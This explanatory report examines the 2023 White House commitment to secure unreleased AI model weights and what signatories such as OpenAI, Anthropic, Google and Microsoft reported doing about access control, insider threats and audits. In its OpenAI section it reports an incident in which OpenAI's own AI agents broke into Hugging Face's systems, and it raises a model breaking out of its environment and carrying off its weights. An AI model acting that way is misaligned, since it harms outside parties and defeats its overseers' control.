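# The July 2023 White House commitment to protect unreleased AI model weights: what companies did and how far it can be checked

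## What did the companies promise about model weights in July 2023?

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden met the leaders of seven US artificial intelligence companies at the White House and announced that the companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. In the third, the companies promised to invest in protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, against hackers and people inside their own organisations. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, for a total of sixteen.

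### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit its training data. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes them as a software file listing billions to trillions of numbers that stand for connections between artificial neurons. The model's abilities, from mathematics to essay writing, come from these numbers, although nobody can read the abilities off them directly. The same commentary puts the cost of training a frontier system (one of the most capable of its time) at tens of millions of dollars in 2023. A thief who copies the finished file gets the result of that investment, and running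 it takes far less computing power than producing it did. RAND, a US research institute, wrote in 2024 that a theft of weights would give the attacker an AI organisation's "crown jewels" and an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them.

The file is also small for something so expensive. Seventy billion numbers stored at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report from the day of the announcement, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, noted that much of the software behind these programs fits on a thumb drive when compressed.

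Most leading developers keep a model's weights on servers they control and let the public use the model through a website or a paid programming interface. Weights held this way are unreleased, even if millions of people use the model. After launch, the developer can still refuse a request, ban a customer or repair a fault, and a repair reaches every user at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer lacks these powers because each holder runs a separate copy and decides whether to install a repair.

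Someone who steals a model's weights can use them much as if they had downloaded an open-weight model, though without permission. The original file stays in place, so the company may not notice the theft for some time, and it cannot delete copies on other people's machines. A court can punish the thief but cannot establish that no further copy exists. The thief can also undo the safeguards that the developer trained into the model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning, to bring back the suppressed behaviour. Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight language model, in the week of the White House announcement, and Scharre and colleagues report that a version with its safeguards removed appeared online within a day.

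An outsider who wants to steal the weights first has to break in, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the company's software or tricking an employee out of a password. The insider threat is the risk that an employee, a contractor or another person with legitimate access steals or leaks the weights. Defenses against break-ins don't stop someone who already has access, so the company has to limit how many people can reach the file and monitor what they do with it.

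In practice, insider and outsider threats overlap. An outsider who logs in with a stolen password appears in the company's systems as the employee who owns it, and a foreign government that cannot hack its way in can try to recruit an employee. Microsoft, for example, spent the week before it signed countering a Chinese government-organised hack of US officials' emails, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The attackers had apparently obtained a private key that Microsoft used to authenticate email, one of the company's most closely guarded pieces of code.

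### What officials feared in 2023

US officials had warned AI companies about theft for months before the ceremony. In spring 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a House subcommittee that the government had urged companies to secure their AI intellectual property because it "will be a target of our adversaries". Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023) points out that he did not name China, though he regularly described it as the leading state threat to American intellectual property. Bloomberg News' *US Warns of China’s IP-Theft ‘Playbook’ for AI, Advanced Tech* (2023) reported that Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, argued in June that China had used theft and subsidies to build up its wireless-network industry and would do the same in AI if the United States allowed it.

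The companies seem to have taken the danger seriously enough to ask for help. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. According to the fact sheet that accompanied the July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House then held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request. In an interview cited in CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*, Anne Neuberger, a senior White House cybersecurity official, also said the government had given defensive briefings to leading AI firms.

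A week after the announcement, FBI officials told reporters that foreign states were targeting American AI companies, universities and government laboratories. They singled out China, which one senior official accused of "stealing our AI technology and data", according to VOA's *FBI warns about China theft of US AI technology* (2023). They said the methods included legal ones, such as foreign investment, and particularly stressed the recruitment of American talent. By September an NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, and the agency set up an AI security centre, according to SecurityWeek.

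These warnings concerned intentions and AI technology broadly. Neither Nakasone nor the FBI officials whom CyberScoop quoted named a stolen model, and the FBI's list of targets (algorithms, data expertise, computing infrastructure) did not include weights. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden did not mention weights either, speaking more loosely of "safeguarding their models against cyber threats" and of managing risks to national security. The White House explained its focus on weights in the July fact sheet, calling them "the most essential part of an AI system".

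### The commitment, duty by duty

The heading of the third commitment is "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The three sentences that follow, 87 words in all, contain four duties. The companies promised to invest, meaning to put in money and effort, but they did not promise that nobody would ever steal their weights.

Under the first duty, companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of covered models as "core intellectual property for their business", especially with regard to hacking and insiders. The White House text does not specify how a company should protect core intellectual property, so the promise sets no particular level of protection. A company that is careless with its other core intellectual property could be equally careless with its weights and claim, with some justification, to have kept its promise.

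The document also does not define "unreleased". The most natural reading covers all weights that the developer has not published, including those of models sold as a service. But the clause on scope, on the same page, lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as "currently released models", although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published their weights. "Released" there clearly means that the public can use the product. If it meant the same in the third commitment, a company's duty to protect a model's weights would end at launch, just when the model became commercially valuable. That is very unlikely to have been the intention, and the fact sheet favours the wider reading because it refers to the release of the weights themselves, but a company could still argue for the narrower one.

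The second duty is access control. Companies will limit access to the weights to "those whose job function requires it". Security specialists call this rule least privilege. It is the most concrete part of the commitment, since one could at least in principle count the people with access. But the text sets no number, and each company decides what a job requires. One developer might let every researcher who trains or tests models copy the weights, while another might let the same researchers only send prompts to the model. Both would be limiting access by job function. The rule also refers only to people. Software does much of the reading and copying of weights in an AI company, and the commitment does not address its permissions.

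Third, the companies promised to set up a "robust insider threat detection program". Such a programme typically involves logging who opens sensitive files and checking for unusual behaviour, such as a large transfer at night by someone about to leave for a competitor. The White House said the programme should be consistent with the protections that the company gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets, but did not list components or explain "robust".

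That standard works tolerably for a company like Google or Microsoft, which had valuable secrets and staff to guard them long before it had large language models. It is nearly circular for a young company whose main product is a model. The weights are probably that company's most valuable secret, so it has promised to protect them as well as it protects them. Two signatories could therefore keep the same promise with very different levels of security.

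The last duty is to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". "Working with" extends the duty beyond files in storage to weights in use, when a company copies them onto many machines to train the model further or to answer customers. The commitment does not define "appropriately" or specify which attackers the protection should stop, although officials kept warning about state theft. An environment that would stop an employee or a criminal gang might not stop a foreign intelligence service. The commitment also does not cite a technical standard. The drafters could have cited one, since the second commitment, on information sharing, refers companies to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

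On the day the commitments were announced, The New York Times complained that the companies had promised strict cybersecurity with "no specificity about what that means", in the version that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried, and that they had an interest in guarding their intellectual property anyway. A promise that matches a company's self-interest changes little, but the company also has a reason to keep it. It is less clear how strong that reason is, since a company that loses its weights bears the commercial loss while the harm from misuse falls mostly on other people.

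### Deliberate release

The word "unsanctioned" kept open-weight developers in the agreement, because the commitment covers theft and leaks but leaves a company free to publish its weights whenever it chooses. The White House fact sheet said that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", but this phrase does not appear in the text of the commitment, and considering the risks would require little of a company anyway.

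In a commentary with colleagues, Paul Scharre called the gloss "a gaping hole", because other people can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, read the silence more as a sign of disagreement among the signatories. Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant to publish theirs, sometimes citing misuse. Supporters of open release answered that it lets outsiders hold developers to account and find faults. Given this disagreement, the signatories were unlikely to agree on a common rule about when to publish. A company could therefore spend heavily to protect a model from foreign spies, then put the same weights on the internet, and still keep the commitment, provided it had considered the security risks before publishing.

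### Which models the promise covers

All of these duties apply only to "models in scope". In the first round, in July 2023, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models more powerful than any then released, and named GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic), PaLM 2 (Google), Titan (Amazon) and, for images, DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) among the released models. In the second round, in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison from the industry frontier to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The wording of the third commitment stayed the same.

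Tim Fist observed in the commentary by Scharre and colleagues that the July commitments did not cover systems less capable than GPT-4 or equal to it, and apparently did not cover narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. GPT-4 itself, a well-known model and an obvious target for theft, was therefore excluded on the day OpenAI made the commitment. OpenAI may well have guarded GPT-4's weights closely, but it had not promised the White House that it would.

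A hypothetical case shows how the two clauses differ. Suppose that in September 2023 a broad test of ability gave GPT-4, the strongest released model, 80 points and a smaller company's best model 50. The company then trains a successor that scores 65. The September clause covers the successor because it scores higher than the company's own earlier model, so the company must restrict access to the weights and watch for insider threats. The July clause does not cover it because it scores lower than GPT-4. Both clauses would cover a later model that scored 90, and neither would cover one that scored 45.

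The difference in signatories probably explains the change. Fist had noted that the first seven included most of the organisations able to build frontier models. Most of the September companies were not competing at the frontier, so the July clause would have had many of them making a promise about models they had no plans to build.

Read literally, though, the September clause leaves out some models that the July clause covers, which is an awkward gap in a promise about unreleased weights. If a company already has a finished but unreleased model with 85 points when it signs, the July clause covers that model because it is more powerful than any released model. The September clause does not, because it covers only models more powerful than the most advanced one the company has produced, and this model is the most advanced one.

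Both versions are unclear in two more ways. Neither says how to measure "overall more powerful", whether by test score or computing power, so each company judges for itself. "Current" could also mean either at the time of signing or at the time the question is asked. If it means at signing, the July clause covers nearly every flagship model once the industry has moved past GPT-4. If it means when the question is asked, a model is covered only while it is more powerful than everything on the market, and stops being covered when it is launched and becomes the frontier. The list of named models in the July text suggests a fixed date, but the September text has no such list.

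The September preamble also had a new sentence, under which companies' responsibilities vary with their roles in AI development and the management of each commitment depends on each system's capabilities. A later signatory that did little to protect its weights could cite either qualification as a justification.

### Signatories, duration and penalties

The companies signed in three rounds.

| Date | Companies | Scope clause |
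|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More powerful than the current industry frontier |
| September 12, 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | More powerful than the company's own most advanced model |
| July 26, 2024 | Apple | Not stated in the announcement |

It is unclear whether the September clause also replaced the July one for the first seven companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a later study of how the signatories behaved, says the White House modified the scope of the commitments when the eight joined, which could mean that one amended text applies to everybody. But the White House presented September as a second round of commitments from eight additional companies, and did not announce that the first seven had agreed to new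 terms. It is safer to assume that each group is bound by the words it signed. Apple's position is harder to settle, because the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) covers Apple's accession in one sentence and does not indicate which version the company accepted.

The commitments have no expiry date. Companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", a formula that appears in both the July and the September texts. Nobody has the task of deciding when a regulation is similar enough, and it is unclear whether a law about weights alone would end only the third commitment or all eight. In 2023 this may have seemed a minor point, because the administration expected the promises to be short-lived. It called them a "bridge to government action" in September,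 and Biden had said in July that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, regulations and oversight. (Later laws did take up the protection of weights, with uneven results.)

There is no penalty for breaking the promise. The July and September documents contain no fine, complaints procedure or way to expel a signatory. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The third commitment does not provide for an outside examiner at all. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told them that technology companies had a poor record of acting on voluntary pledges. Biden, however, had told the executives that the commitments were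 "real, and they're concrete".

Fist welcomed the pledges but asked for a way for companies to prove they had met them. He thought this mattered most for security, because a company can adopt a measure that is too weak to stop anyone. The first and sixth commitments require companies to publish their safety procedures and accounts of their new models, but the third does not require any reporting, so each signatory could decide how much to disclose about the protection of its weights.

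## What have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported doing to protect their weights?

The third commitment did not require companies to report anything, but two months after the July ceremony the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas that the request covered, one of which was "security controls including securing model weights".

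The same page links to policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven first-round signatories. A UK Government press release from the same day, October 27, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, mentions only six, omitting Inflection. The most likely explanation is that Inflection answered late and the government added its policy afterwards. The companies also describe the request differently. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* refers to nine areas and to a letter of October 5, while Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the minister had asked about seven. Google DeepMind's answer covers all nine anyway, so the difference probably doesn't matter.

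The UK Government asked companies for their policies but did not require evidence such as access logs or auditors' reports. Each company could decide how much to write. The government also published its own list of good practices for AI developers that day, but described it as a reference that nobody had to adopt. On weights, Google DeepMind wrote several paragraphs, OpenAI wrote one, and Anthropic wrote a few sentences that referred readers to a blog post.

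### OpenAI

In its answer to the British request, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner. Everyone else used the models through a programming interface, which is the usual arrangement for unreleased weights, and OpenAI described this as existing practice. But if Microsoft held a copy, it also had to restrict access to people whose jobs required it, and OpenAI's answer did not cover how Microsoft did so.

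OpenAI reported less about insider threats. It repeated the heading of the third commitment almost word for word, as something it was "continuing to invest in", and gave as examples a $1 million grant programme for AI-powered cybersecurity and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders between $200 and $20,000 for reporting security flaws. Both may improve security in general, but neither would catch an employee who copies a file. The bounty fits the fourth White House commitment, on outside reporting of vulnerabilities, much better than the third.

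In December 2023, OpenAI added a promise about future models in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of a policy that grades how dangerous a model is and sets the safeguards each grade requires. The company committed to tailoring its security to any model that posed a "high" or "critical" risk before safeguards, in order to prevent exfiltration (the removal of the weights from its systems). This made the protection of weights depend on what a model could do, a link the White House text had made only through its scope clause.

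#### AccessManager and the research environments

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on June 5, 2024, was the first detailed account. It describes the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models. Unreleased weights are first on its list of things to protect because, in OpenAI's words, they "represent core intellectual property". That phrase is so close to the first of the four duties that OpenAI probably had the White House text in mind, although the paper does not mention it.

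OpenAI's account centres on AccessManager, a service it built to control which employees may use which internal resources. A researcher who needs a model's weights first searches AccessManager for the storage that holds them. GPT-4, which OpenAI has connected to the service, then suggests a role (a set of permissions) that would give the researcher access. This is meant to steer employees towards narrow roles, because those who can't find the right one tend to request a broad one that also gives access to many other resources. The researcher requests the role, and AccessManager forwards the request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource.

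OpenAI's policy can be lenient for ordinary resources, but more than one person has to approve access to storage that contains weights. The researcher's access then expires after a fixed period unless someone renews it. OpenAI keeps humans involved in both the request and the approval in case GPT-4 proposes the wrong access role.

Requiring a second person's approval prevents a single corrupt or careless manager from handing out the weights. Expiry removes permissions from people who have finished the work they needed them for. It also limits the damage from a stolen password, because the account may no longer have access to anything valuable. Together, these steps put into practice the rule that only people whose job requires access should have it. OpenAI described the system in the present tense, as one already in use.

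OpenAI did not say how many approvers a request needs, how long access lasts, how many people have it at any time, or what approvers must check before they agree. How strict the approval requirement is depends on these details. OpenAI's description would fit two teammates who approve each other's requests for a year at a time as well as two senior security officers who grant access for an afternoon.

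AccessManager controls people's access, while other parts of the architecture restrict software, which the White House commitment did not cover. OpenAI runs its research programs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and manages them with Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing work across many machines. OpenAI wrote that Kubernetes gives each program only the permissions it needs. The company also limits which users and programs can retrieve credentials, and for some higher-risk tasks it further isolates the program from the machine it runs on.

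The environment also limits outgoing traffic to internet addresses that OpenAI has approved. The storage that holds the weights connects to the environment by a private link, which reduces its exposure to the internet. A thief who reached the weights would still have to get a very large file out, either through an approved address or by a route that the network does not control, such as a physical device. Changes to the infrastructure need approval from several people, so if the rule works as OpenAI described it, an employee could not approve a new address alone.

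Detection is the least visible part. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's identity service flags unusual logins and that a "mosaic of detective controls" backs up its other measures, but it deliberately withheld the details of those controls. This is reasonable, because an employee who knows what triggers an alarm can avoid triggering it. But it leaves the duty to run a robust insider threat detection programme almost undocumented, since readers can't tell an elaborate programme from a thin one.

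The post introduces its list of controls on weights with the words "these measures may include", which taken literally commits OpenAI to none of them. Elsewhere, however, it states flatly that access to weights requires approval by several people and that the company blocks outgoing traffic by default, so the list is not entirely hypothetical. A more important qualification is that OpenAI wrote that research sometimes makes it vital to allow exceptions, with other controls to compensate. It did not say how often it grants these exceptions or whether any of them concern weights.

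The post also covers only OpenAI's research environment, not the machines that run its products for customers or the permissions of the Microsoft engineers who maintain the hardware.

#### The 2025 update and the 2026 framework

OpenAI reviewed its record in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It wrote that it had made "significant investments" in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. The commitment's heading uses the verb "invest", so the simplest evidence would have been a sum of money or a number of security staff, but OpenAI gave neither. It mentioned strict access controls and penetration tests (attempts by hired specialists to break in), but added little to its June 2024 post, which it linked to for details.

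OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* closed a gap by requiring safeguards once a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to launch it. A dangerous model can do harm if it is stolen before launch, so a rule that applied only at launch would come too late.

OpenAI's fullest list of protections is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28, 2026, and wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the heading "protection of unreleased model weights", OpenAI reports that it encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access through multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity), approval by several people and detailed logs. It says it also controls and inspects the buildings that house the machines.

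OpenAI reports separate controls for employees who work with weights through a software interface instead of handling the files. Only authorised staff may use such an interface, and OpenAI regularly reviews their access and limits their rate of use. Because weights are large, rate limits make a model take longer to copy, which gives more chances to catch someone doing it.

The framework also discloses some of what the 2024 post withheld about insiders. It says OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly, and watches for anomalous activity inside the company. These measures are unsurprising for a large technology company, and the framework does not define "anomalous" or explain what happens after an alert. Still, it gives more detail than OpenAI had previously published on this duty, and it describes the measures as current practice, whereas the earlier wording was "may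 include".

Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit protects them from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable. To run the model, however, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights and hold them in memory, where someone who controls that machine may be able to read them. The list does not mention this limit. The commitment covers "storing and working with" the weights, and for working with them, isolating the machines matters more than encryption.

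#### Hardening for Astra

That isolation became OpenAI's main concern in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still under development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had begun to introduce stricter measures during development, including stronger protection and encryption of weights, tighter limits on network access and additional monitoring. OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

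OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described the work in more detail. By then OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing privileges (permissions that stay active without renewal) and separated risky programs from the internet, so that breaking into one program would not by itself provide a way out. The company was still improving how it collected and monitored security logs, and a "significant number" of Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to the new environments.

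This account is in tension with OpenAI's May 2026 framework, which described tightly managed access and continuously monitored environments, but does not contradict it. A company can closely guard the storage that holds its weights and be laxer about the systems around it, and OpenAI did not say that any of the privileges it removed had given access to the weights. The measures listed in May were not yet a finished system, since by August part of the hardening was in place and part was still planned.

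The episode also changed whom the protections were meant to stop. The White House text addressed hackers and company insiders, but OpenAI was now building barriers against programs that its own models write and run inside its research clusters. A model that can break out of its environment might also be able to take weights with it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published its account first, on July 25, 2023, four days after the White House ceremony. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), the company argued that developers must secure advanced models to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". That is a higher standard than the one it had just accepted at the White House, which was to treat unreleased weights like its own most valuable secrets.

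Anthropic's main measure is what it calls two-party control. Nobody has permanent access to the systems it relies on to develop, train, host and run its models. An employee who needs access must give a business reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access is temporary. The design resembles the one OpenAI described a year later but adds a written reason, which an investigator can compare with what the employee did.

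Two-party control limits access to the weights and makes theft by a lone employee harder, because that employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. But it does not detect theft. Two employees could conspire, or one could approve requests without reading them, and the post does not describe a programme for noticing that the weights are leaving. The rule also covers only the people to whom Anthropic applies it. The company mentioned that cloud providers host frontier models, and an administrator at such a provider may be able to reach the machines without asking anyone at Anthropic.

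The other measures concern the software around the model. Anthropic named two existing sets of practices, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Secure Software Development Framework and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a scheme for recording where each piece of a program came from. Together they create what the company called a chain of custody, which lets it trace a deployed model back to its developer. This helps against tampering, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into a tool that Anthropic's engineers trust in order to reach the weights, but it does not by itself prevent anyone from copying a file.

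In its July 2023 post, Anthropic wrote that it "is implementing" two-party controls and both software standards, and it introduced the whole list as practices it was adopting. Anthropic did not say in the post which systems already had these measures or when the rest would get them. It added that it would need stronger protections as its models became more capable.

Anthropic's answer to the British request does not show whether the company had finished introducing two-party control by October. In the relevant section, *Security controls including securing model weights*, Anthropic says it has consistently advocated stronger security at AI laboratories and refers readers to a blog post for its practices. This is almost certainly the July post, since the answer repeats some of the post's sentences nearly unchanged.

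Anthropic later tied its protections to AI Safety Levels (ASL), which require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a security standard for ASL-2, and the company activated ASL-3 measures in May 2025. It also maintains a public page that matches its actions to its commitments. The July 2023 post describes what Anthropic was introducing when it signed, so it is not a description of the company's present security.

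### Google

In its answer to the British government, Google DeepMind wrote that it develops, trains and stores its models within Google's own infrastructure, protected by Google's central security teams. Google therefore does not have to rely on another company's cloud, whereas OpenAI relies on Microsoft's. The defenses Google built for the rest of the company also protect its models.

Google's answer lists many of these defenses, including a zero-trust architecture that checks every request, even those from people and devices inside the company's network. Google also tests its software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks it. Its security staff review plans for new systems, and several red teams (groups that act as attackers) look for weaknesses. A Detection and Response team monitors all of Google's products and infrastructure around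 the clock, handing off work between time zones.

This team includes a group dedicated to "insider threat and abuse", which is the detail most relevant to the White House commitment. Google DeepMind said the group already existed, which addresses the third duty more directly than anything OpenAI or Anthropic said in 2023. The company did not say how many people work in the group or whether they watch access to weights in particular.

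Google DeepMind's answer is weakest on access control. Zero trust is a principle for checking requests, and it doesn't determine which requests a company should grant. A company could verify identities very well and still let thousands of verified engineers copy its best model. Google DeepMind did not describe a rule about who may read or copy weights, or an approval process like OpenAI's. Access controls appear in the section on security only in an example, where engineers with machine-learning expertise propose a remedy if someone finds a weakness in the controls around a model.

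This is typical of Google's answer. Nearly all the measures under its heading on securing model weights protect the company in general. That is a respectable approach, and the commitment is to treat weights like other core intellectual property. But readers learn little about whether Google treats a file of weights differently from any other valuable file.

Elsewhere in the same document, Google DeepMind addressed weights specifically, writing that it was building on its existing measures "to harden guardrails against potential exfiltration" of weights that pose significant risks of misuse. It was also still exploring a system of risk categories, in which models in the higher categories would receive strict information security. It thought such methods were unlikely to be necessary for the models of 2023.

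Google's Frontier Safety Framework is organised around Critical Capability Levels, thresholds of ability above which a model could cause serious harm. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* reported in February 2025 that an updated version contained new guidelines on security risks. MediaPost's *Google Updates AI Principles Focused On Risk* reported that the update recommends security levels for the different capability thresholds, to show where the company needs the strongest protection against theft of weights, and sets out a more consistent procedure for applying the measures.

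A recommended level of security is a target that Google's engineers can use to decide how well to protect a model that crosses a threshold. It also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, which the White House text did not, but it doesn't show that any particular model has that protection now. According to these documents, Google's general defenses and insider-threat team were in place in 2023, while the protections designed for weights were at first in preparation and later took the form of recommendations.

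### Which measures did outsiders check?

The table compares the reported measures with the four duties. "In place" means the company described a measure as operating, and the dates show when the company made each statement.

| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic (July 2023) | Google (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat weights as core intellectual property | Stated as policy, 2024 | Stated aim of security beyond ordinary commercial practice | General company security in place; extra hardening for weights under way |
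| Access control | Approval by several people and expiring grants, in place 2024 | Two-party control, being introduced | Zero-trust checks in place; no rule given for weights |
| Insider threat detection | Screening, training and monitoring, in place 2026 | No detection programme described | Dedicated team, in place |
| Secure environment | Limits on outgoing traffic, in place 2024; stricter isolation partly in place, August 2026 | Secure development standards, being introduced | Own infrastructure with round-the-clock monitoring, in place |

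Very few of these entries have any outside confirmation. The best case is OpenAI's research environment, where it keeps unreleased weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had carried out a penetration test there, which is an attempt to break in. OpenAI did not name the consultancy or publish the results, so readers can't tell whether the defenses held. Such a test also shows more about defenses against outside hackers than against insiders, unless the testers begin with an employee's access.

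OpenAI has also pointed to formal audits since 2023, in particular SOC 2 Type 2, in which an independent accounting firm examines whether an organisation's security controls worked over a period of time, usually several months. The audited company decides which systems are examined. In its answer to the British government, OpenAI listed the audit among its measures to protect personal information, and in June 2024 it was still "exploring compliance regimes" for its research environment. The early audits therefore probably covered the products OpenAI sells, but not the clusters on which it trains models.

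The situation may have improved by 2026. OpenAI listed SOC 2 audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, as evidence for a security programme that protects weights among other assets. But it did not say which systems the auditors examined. An auditor could certify that a company has a sound general process for granting access without checking who can copy its newest model.

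Google DeepMind wrote that its routine security audits "can involve" outside experts, which leaves open whether any had examined how it protects weights. It also pays independent researchers who find flaws, but they use their own resources and have the same access as any outside user. They might find a way in from the internet, but they could not test whether an engineer inside the company could steal a model. Anthropic's July 2023 post does not mention an outside examination.

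Even so, the three companies disclosed more than most signatories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen signatories on what they had published up to the end of 2024, and only five, including these three, scored above zero on weight security.

As of August 2026, OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before launch, Help Net Security reported. The announced evaluation would test how well the model could attack other people's computers, not how well OpenAI protected the model's weights.

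## What have Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the other signatories reported doing?

OpenAI trains its models on Microsoft's machines, and Amazon offers Anthropic's models to customers through its cloud service. Microsoft and Amazon have to protect the weights of the models they train, but they also run buildings, networks and servers on which other signatories keep theirs. The weight-security commitment mentions only the duty to protect their own weights. Both companies have written at length about security, but it is often hard to tell whose weights they mean.

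### Microsoft

Microsoft (2023) answered the British request of October 2023 with a document that includes a section on securing model weights. Most of that section describes the company's general defenses, such as the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices that every Microsoft product team must follow. In the only sentence on measures specific to weights, Microsoft wrote that it encrypts them in storage and in transit "where applicable" and applies stricter controls according to risk, for example to highly capable models.

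Microsoft did not say what the stricter controls were or how capable a model had to be to receive them. The footnote to the sentence links to a list of additional commitments that Microsoft (2023) had published in July. Because the list describes what Microsoft promised to do, it is little evidence that the controls existed, though they may well have.

Microsoft also wrote that it logs and keeps requests for physical access to its data centres and analyses them for anomalies, and that staff with an approved business need get access for a limited time. The footnotes make clear that the passage covers only physical access. It does not describe the access log an examiner would want to see, because an employee who copies a file over the network from another city does not enter the building.

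*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* nonetheless cited the logging when it credited Microsoft with limiting access to weights. The credit has some basis, since Microsoft also reported "strong identity and access control" for its AI environments, but Microsoft gave no rule about who may copy a model. The reviewers gave no credit on insider threats because they found no detection programme connected with Microsoft's Phi models or its AI services. However, Microsoft had written that it monitors its AI environments for internal as well as external threats. That brief claim is closer to the duty on insider threats than the data-centre log is to the duty to limit access to weights.

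Microsoft also did not say how it protects the weights that OpenAI distributes to it. It asked readers to consult its answers together with OpenAI's, but its section on weights does not mention OpenAI's models. The two sets of answers show that Microsoft has the weights and that its general security practices include encryption and monitoring. Neither company said how many Microsoft employees could access GPT-4's weights.

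Microsoft reported that since July it had linked its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI products, with its Security Development Lifecycle. This may help product teams spot risks earlier, but it doesn't restrict anyone's access to weights. Microsoft has since revised the standard, and SecurityBrief reported that the company now puts more emphasis on the identities of AI agents, the tools they may use and the monitoring of their actions. The revision covers permissions for software, which the White House text left out, but it addresses agents acting for users rather than the theft of a model.

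#### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft's largest security effort since it signed is the Secure Future Initiative, which it started in November 2023 and expanded in 2024 after intruders broke into its systems. Its stated aims are to design products with security in mind, turn protections on by default and run the company's own systems more safely. The work covers six areas: identities and secrets, tenants and production systems, networks, engineering systems, threat detection, and threat response. A tenant is one organisation's separate area of the cloud. In a September 2024 progress report, Microsoft said it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the effort and had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants.

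None of the six areas is specific to AI models, and 34,000 is not the number of people guarding weights. Some of the work still helps to protect weights. An intruder who finds a forgotten tenant with live permissions can use it to get into the company's systems, then try to reach the storage that holds a model, whether Microsoft's or OpenAI's. Closing that tenant protects the weights, along with source code and payroll records.

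The programme does much less to control access within the company. Microsoft could remove every stray account and still let several thousand legitimate ones copy a model. The headline figures do not separate work on AI systems from other work, so an outsider can't tell what share concerns weights, though it is probably small.

### Amazon

When Amazon joined the commitments in July 2023, it described them as building on its existing approach to secure AI, which makes it hard to attribute later measures to the promise. It first wrote about its own weights in October. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its reply to the British government, states that the company's "logical and physical security" protects the Titan models and their weights. Logical security means software protections such as permissions, and physical security means things like locks and guards.

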